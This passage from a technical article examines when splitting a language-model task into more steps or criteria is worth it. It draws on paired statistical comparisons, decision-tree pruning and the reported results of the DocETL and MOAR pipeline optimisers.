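No study has validated a general stopping point for splitting steps or criteria. A developer can still test a particular split by comparing it with the unsplit version on the same held-out items. Decision trees offer a useful precedent for choosing among versions with different numbers of parts, because statisticians faced a similar problem with them in the 1980s.

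### A test for one more split

Suppose a single model call answers 70% of 200 held-out items correctly, and a three-step version answers 74%. The three-step version fixes 22 of the single call's errors but gets 14 other items wrong that the single call got right, so the two differ on 36 items, or 18%. The variance per item is 0.18 − 0.04² ≈ 0.178, which gives the 4-point gain a standard error of √(0.178/200), or about 3 points. The 95% interval runs from 2 points worse to 10 points better, so the gain could be noise. By the sample-size formula given earlier, reliably detecting a real gain of 4 points would take about 870 items.

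Repeated runs make the comparison more precise. For each item, the developer averages each version's results over the runs and subtracts one average from the other. The standard error is the standard deviation of these 200 differences divided by √200, however many runs there are. If two runs of the unsplit version differ on 20 items, much of the disagreement between the two versions on 36 items may be variation between runs, which averaging would reduce.

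When developers split a criterion into several, they must compare the verdicts with human labels or known answers. Scores from before and after the split are not comparable, because stricter criteria can lower every answer's score without judging any answer more accurately.

The unsplit version should also get the same budget. If the split version makes three calls per item, the unsplit one can make three attempts and take a vote, provided a program can compare the answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the advantages of agent teams, and many disappeared under this kind of comparison. If the gain remains, the developer can calculate what it costs. At half a cent per call, two extra calls cost 1 cent per item, so a 4-point gain costs 25 cents per additional correct answer.

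An overall gain can hide a useless part, so each new part needs two checks of its own:

- **Does it give the same answer when repeated?** The developer runs the part several times on identical input. Even a small rate of change matters, because it compounds over many steps just as errors do.
- **Does it add something its siblings do not?** Suppose a new criterion disagrees with a sibling on 10% of answers, but also disagrees with its own earlier verdict on 10%. The two criteria may then be the same question in different words.

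A part must be both repeatable and different from its siblings, since a duplicate criterion can be perfectly repeatable and a random one will differ from all its siblings. A part that passes both checks may still be irrelevant to quality, so whether to keep it depends on the comparison with labels.

When an answer must pass every criterion, saved verdicts are enough to measure how much each criterion affects the decisions. If a criterion is the only one that four of 200 answers fail, dropping it changes those four decisions and shifts accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Testing a pipeline step requires a new run without it, because removing the step changes the input to later steps.

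### How statisticians prune a decision tree

A decision tree predicts an outcome from the answers to a series of questions about a case. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2019) describes one that predicts whether paramedics can revive a patient in cardiac arrest. The software finds the question that best divides the patients into two groups, then does the same within each group until the groups are too small to divide or no question helps. The resulting tree had ten final groups. Pruning reduced these to four, and the pruned tree uses only three of the 14 measurements.

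The tree needs pruning because another split never increases its error on the data used to grow it. Penn State's course notes make the same point: this error always favours bigger trees. In *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984), Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone therefore added a charge for size and looked for the tree with the lowest value of

R(T) + α·|T|,

where R(T) is the tree's error, |T| is its number of final groups and α is the charge per group. With α at zero, the full tree wins. As α rises, the best tree shrinks, and each smaller tree is a part of the previous one. This leaves a short list of candidates instead of an enormous number of possible trees.

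The software then chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the data into ten parts, grows and prunes trees on nine of them, and measures the error on the tenth, using each part once for testing. As trees get larger, this error often drops sharply, levels off and then slowly rises. Therneau and Atkinson warn that the choice among trees on the flat part "can be essentially random". The one-standard-error rule therefore treats all trees whose error is within one standard error of the lowest as tied, and selects the simplest.

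In one demonstration, each of 200 cases was a digit on a faulty seven-light display, with 17 extra lights that switched on at random. The pruned tree used six of the seven display lights and none of the random ones. Therneau and Atkinson also report that this method reliably screened out pure noise in simulations.

### Two rules, two answers

Suppose the developer with 200 items also tries a nine-part version, which answers 75% correctly. The last column shows the error plus a penalty of half a percentage point per part.

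| Version | Correct | Error | Error plus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | 140 | 30% | 30.5% |
| Three parts | 148 | 26% | 27.5% |
| Nine parts | 150 | 25% | 29.5% |

A penalty of half a point per part would suit someone who pays half a cent per call and loses $1 for every wrong answer. Three parts would be best at any penalty between about 0.17 and 2 points. Nine parts would be best below that range, and the unsplit version would be best above it.

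The one-standard-error rule also selects three parts. The best score, 75%, has a standard error of 3.1 points, so any version above 71.9% counts as tied with it. The three-part version scores above that cutoff and the unsplit one scores below it.

Yet the paired comparison found that the three-part version's gain was unproved. The two rules have different purposes. The one-standard-error rule selects the simplest version that scores close to the best, on the assumption that the best score is roughly right. The paired comparison keeps the unsplit version unless there is enough evidence to replace it. In this example, the first rule gives a reason to prefer three parts to nine, but whether to split at all remains open.

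The first rule is also much easier to satisfy by luck. If the three-part version were the only alternative and no better than the unsplit one, it would still win by more than 3.1 points about 15% of the time. A developer who must maintain every extra prompt may want stronger evidence.

### Why prune afterwards instead of stopping early?

Feelders (2024), in *Data Mining*, points out that a weak split is sometimes necessary before a good one. Stopping at the first split that brings no gain takes less computation, but it can miss the good split. Suppose a case is positive when exactly one of two conditions holds, and each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. Splitting by the first condition leaves both groups half positive, so it appears useless. Splitting each group by the second condition then classifies every case correctly.

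The same can happen with prompts. Suppose a system must decide whether a contract's notice period has expired. Adding a step that only extracts the dates may not improve the final answer if the next model call still does the arithmetic badly. But once the dates are separate, a short program can do the arithmetic instead. A developer who rejected the extraction step because it brought no gain would never get to try the program.

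A split can also be informative without changing the error. Therneau and Atkinson give an example in which 80% of cases belong to one class. A split produces one group that contains only that class and another in which 54% of cases belong to it. The tree predicts the same class in both groups, so its error stays the same, but the difficult cases are now in one group. Tree-growing software therefore scores a split by how uniform it makes the groups. A prompt developer could similarly check whether a new step isolates the items that the system gets wrong.

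### Where the comparison with trees fails

Each case falls into exactly one final group of a decision tree, so the tree's total error is the weighted sum of the groups' errors. Removing a split affects only the cases that reach it. In a pipeline, however, steps pass work to one another, so changing one step can affect every item.

*Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from public defenders who search police reports for evidence. One step extracts passages and the next combines them. Short passages may be more accurate on their own, but longer ones can lead to a better final result if the second step uses the context to remove duplicates and false alarms, so the best version of the first step depends on the second. Wei and colleagues describe predicting a pipeline's accuracy from the accuracy of its parts as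 an open challenge.

This removes the main computational advantage of pruning. The best three-part pipeline may not be contained in the best nine-part one, so the developer has no short nested list to search and has to run every version. The parts also differ in cost, so a fixed penalty per part is only approximate. Finally, a prompt can be worded in countless ways and its results vary between runs, whereas a tree's question gives the same result every time. A nine-part version may therefore fail because of one bad prompt rather than because it has too many parts.

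The one-standard-error rule is less affected by these differences than the formula is, because it requires only a score for each version and a ranking of the versions from simplest to most complex.

### How DocETL decides whether to split

DocETL is an open-source system for processing documents with language models. A user describes a pipeline of operations, such as extracting facts from each document and then summarising them. Shankar, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *DocETL*, describe its first optimiser, which worked through the pipeline one operation at a time:

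1. It ran the operation on sample documents, and a language model wrote a prompt for checking the results.
2. If this validator found the results satisfactory, the optimiser left the operation alone.
3. Otherwise, another model rewrote the operation using a set of general patterns, such as splitting the document into chunks or the task into separate calls. The optimiser immediately applied the same procedure to each new operation.
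4. The validator rated the results of every candidate, then compared the top six in pairs. The candidate with the most wins replaced the original.

This optimiser stops early, like the systems that split only after a failure. It also has no margin for noise. In the published algorithm, only rewrites enter the list of candidates, so once the validator has rejected the original operation, the optimiser never compares it with its replacements.

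Shankar and colleagues tested the optimiser on 50 legal contracts, from which GPT-4o mini had to extract up to 41 kinds of clause. The optimiser replaced one call per contract with 21, each covering one to three kinds, and added a step to combine the results. Average F1 rose from 0.379 to 0.477, and the share of clauses found rose from 43% to 72%. The cost rose from $0.08 to $1.46.

Splitting may not account for all of this large gain. The split version's passages were more than three times as long on average, and even a modest overlap with the experts' version counted as correct. Telling the model to copy whole clauses might have achieved some of the gain with one call. The test also compared one call with 21, so it does not show whether five would have been enough.

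In a further experiment, a model wrote 30 plans for the same task. Ten split it into a chain of steps, ten split it into independent calls, and ten kept it whole but added a round of checking and correction. Only 12 of the 30 had a higher F1 than the original. Six of the ten chains failed simply because they included a prompt that left out the contract. The independent calls did better than the chains, probably because finding one clause seldom depends on finding another.

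The validator's ranking of the 30 plans had a rank correlation of 0.642 with their ranking by F1, so it put about 82% of pairs in the right order. Such a ranking is useful for discarding bad plans, but the six broken ones were presumably easy to spot, so the validator may have been less accurate on the plans that worked.

In a case study on police records, the optimiser chose a more elaborate pipeline even though scores had levelled off. Shankar and colleagues checked whether the summaries of each officer's misconduct gave a specific name, included a date and place, and described each incident fully. A fairly simple rewrite passed these checks 85.3% of the time on average and cost $0.55. The version the optimiser chose, which also split documents into chunks, passed 86.3% of the time and cost $1.35. With a few hundred summaries per version, a difference of 1 point is well within the noise.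 The one-standard-error rule would have selected the simpler version, although chunking also let the system read the 2% of documents too long for the model.

### Searching over whole pipelines

According to DocETL's *Optimization*, the first optimiser is deprecated. Its replacement, MOAR, tests complete pipelines on a sample and scores them with a function the user writes. It tries rewrites until its budget runs out, without first determining whether an operation needs splitting, and then returns the pipelines with the best accuracy at each cost.

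MOAR avoids some of the short-sightedness of stopping early. To choose which pipeline to rewrite next, it scores each one by how much that pipeline and all its descendants have improved on the best accuracy available at the same cost or less, and adds a bonus for pipelines it has explored little. A weak first rewrite can therefore remain a candidate if later rewrites build on it successfully. MOAR can also merge operations, which lets it undo splits that are not worth their cost.

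Wei and colleagues gave MOAR 40 pipeline evaluations on each of six tasks and tested the results on 100 held-out documents per task. MOAR found a more accurate pipeline than every earlier optimiser did on all six tasks. On the legal contracts, its best F1 was 0.762, compared with 0.471 for DocETL's first optimiser.

Much of that lead came from the choice of model. MOAR could choose among 11 models, while the first optimiser could use only GPT-4o mini. On the contracts and two other tasks, running the original pipeline with the best available model came within 5 points of MOAR's result. On the contracts, a better model therefore helped far more than the first optimiser's splits did. On the other three tasks, MOAR's accuracy was at least 1.3 times that of the original pipeline with any model, so restructuring probably helped there.

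MOAR's search gave no clear sign of having finished. Wei and colleagues looked at 29 of the most accurate pipelines it returned and found that 52% had appeared in the second half of the search and 34% in the last quarter. They take this as evidence that MOAR keeps exploring well. But drawing 40 pipelines at random from an unchanging pool would also have put about half of the best in the second half and about a quarter in the last quarter.

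### Choosing a split is another optimisation loop

A developer who tries many splits and keeps the best is running an optimisation loop, so the same winner's curse applies. Suppose ten ways of splitting a task are all exactly as good as a single call, and any two versions differ on 18% of the 200 items. On average, the best of the ten would still score about 3.3 points higher than the single call, nearly as much as the three-part version's apparent gain.

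MOAR's results show the kind of gap this would produce. Wei and colleagues compared the returned pipelines' accuracy on the 40 documents used in the search with their accuracy on held-out documents. Accuracy was on average 4.7 points lower on the held-out documents, with results ranging from a gain of 0.6 points on the contracts to a loss of 9.7 points on a task about companies' sustainability reports. Part of the drop may be because the 40 documents happened to be easier for every pipeline, including the original.

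DocETL's *Running the Optimizer* warns that optimisation can be unstable and recommends retrying if necessary. That is sensible for recovering from a failed run, but each retry adds candidates, just as trying more splits does.

The two rules should therefore be applied to different data. The developer can compare all the versions on one set of items and choose one using the one-standard-error rule. The developer can then run the paired comparison between the chosen version and the unsplit one on items not used in the search, and use the result to decide whether to adopt the chosen version. With 200 such items and results that differ on 18% of them, this final test can reliably detect a gain of about 8 points. If the expected gain is smaller and no more items are available, the unsplit version is the safer choice unless the extra parts cost almost nothing to run and maintain.
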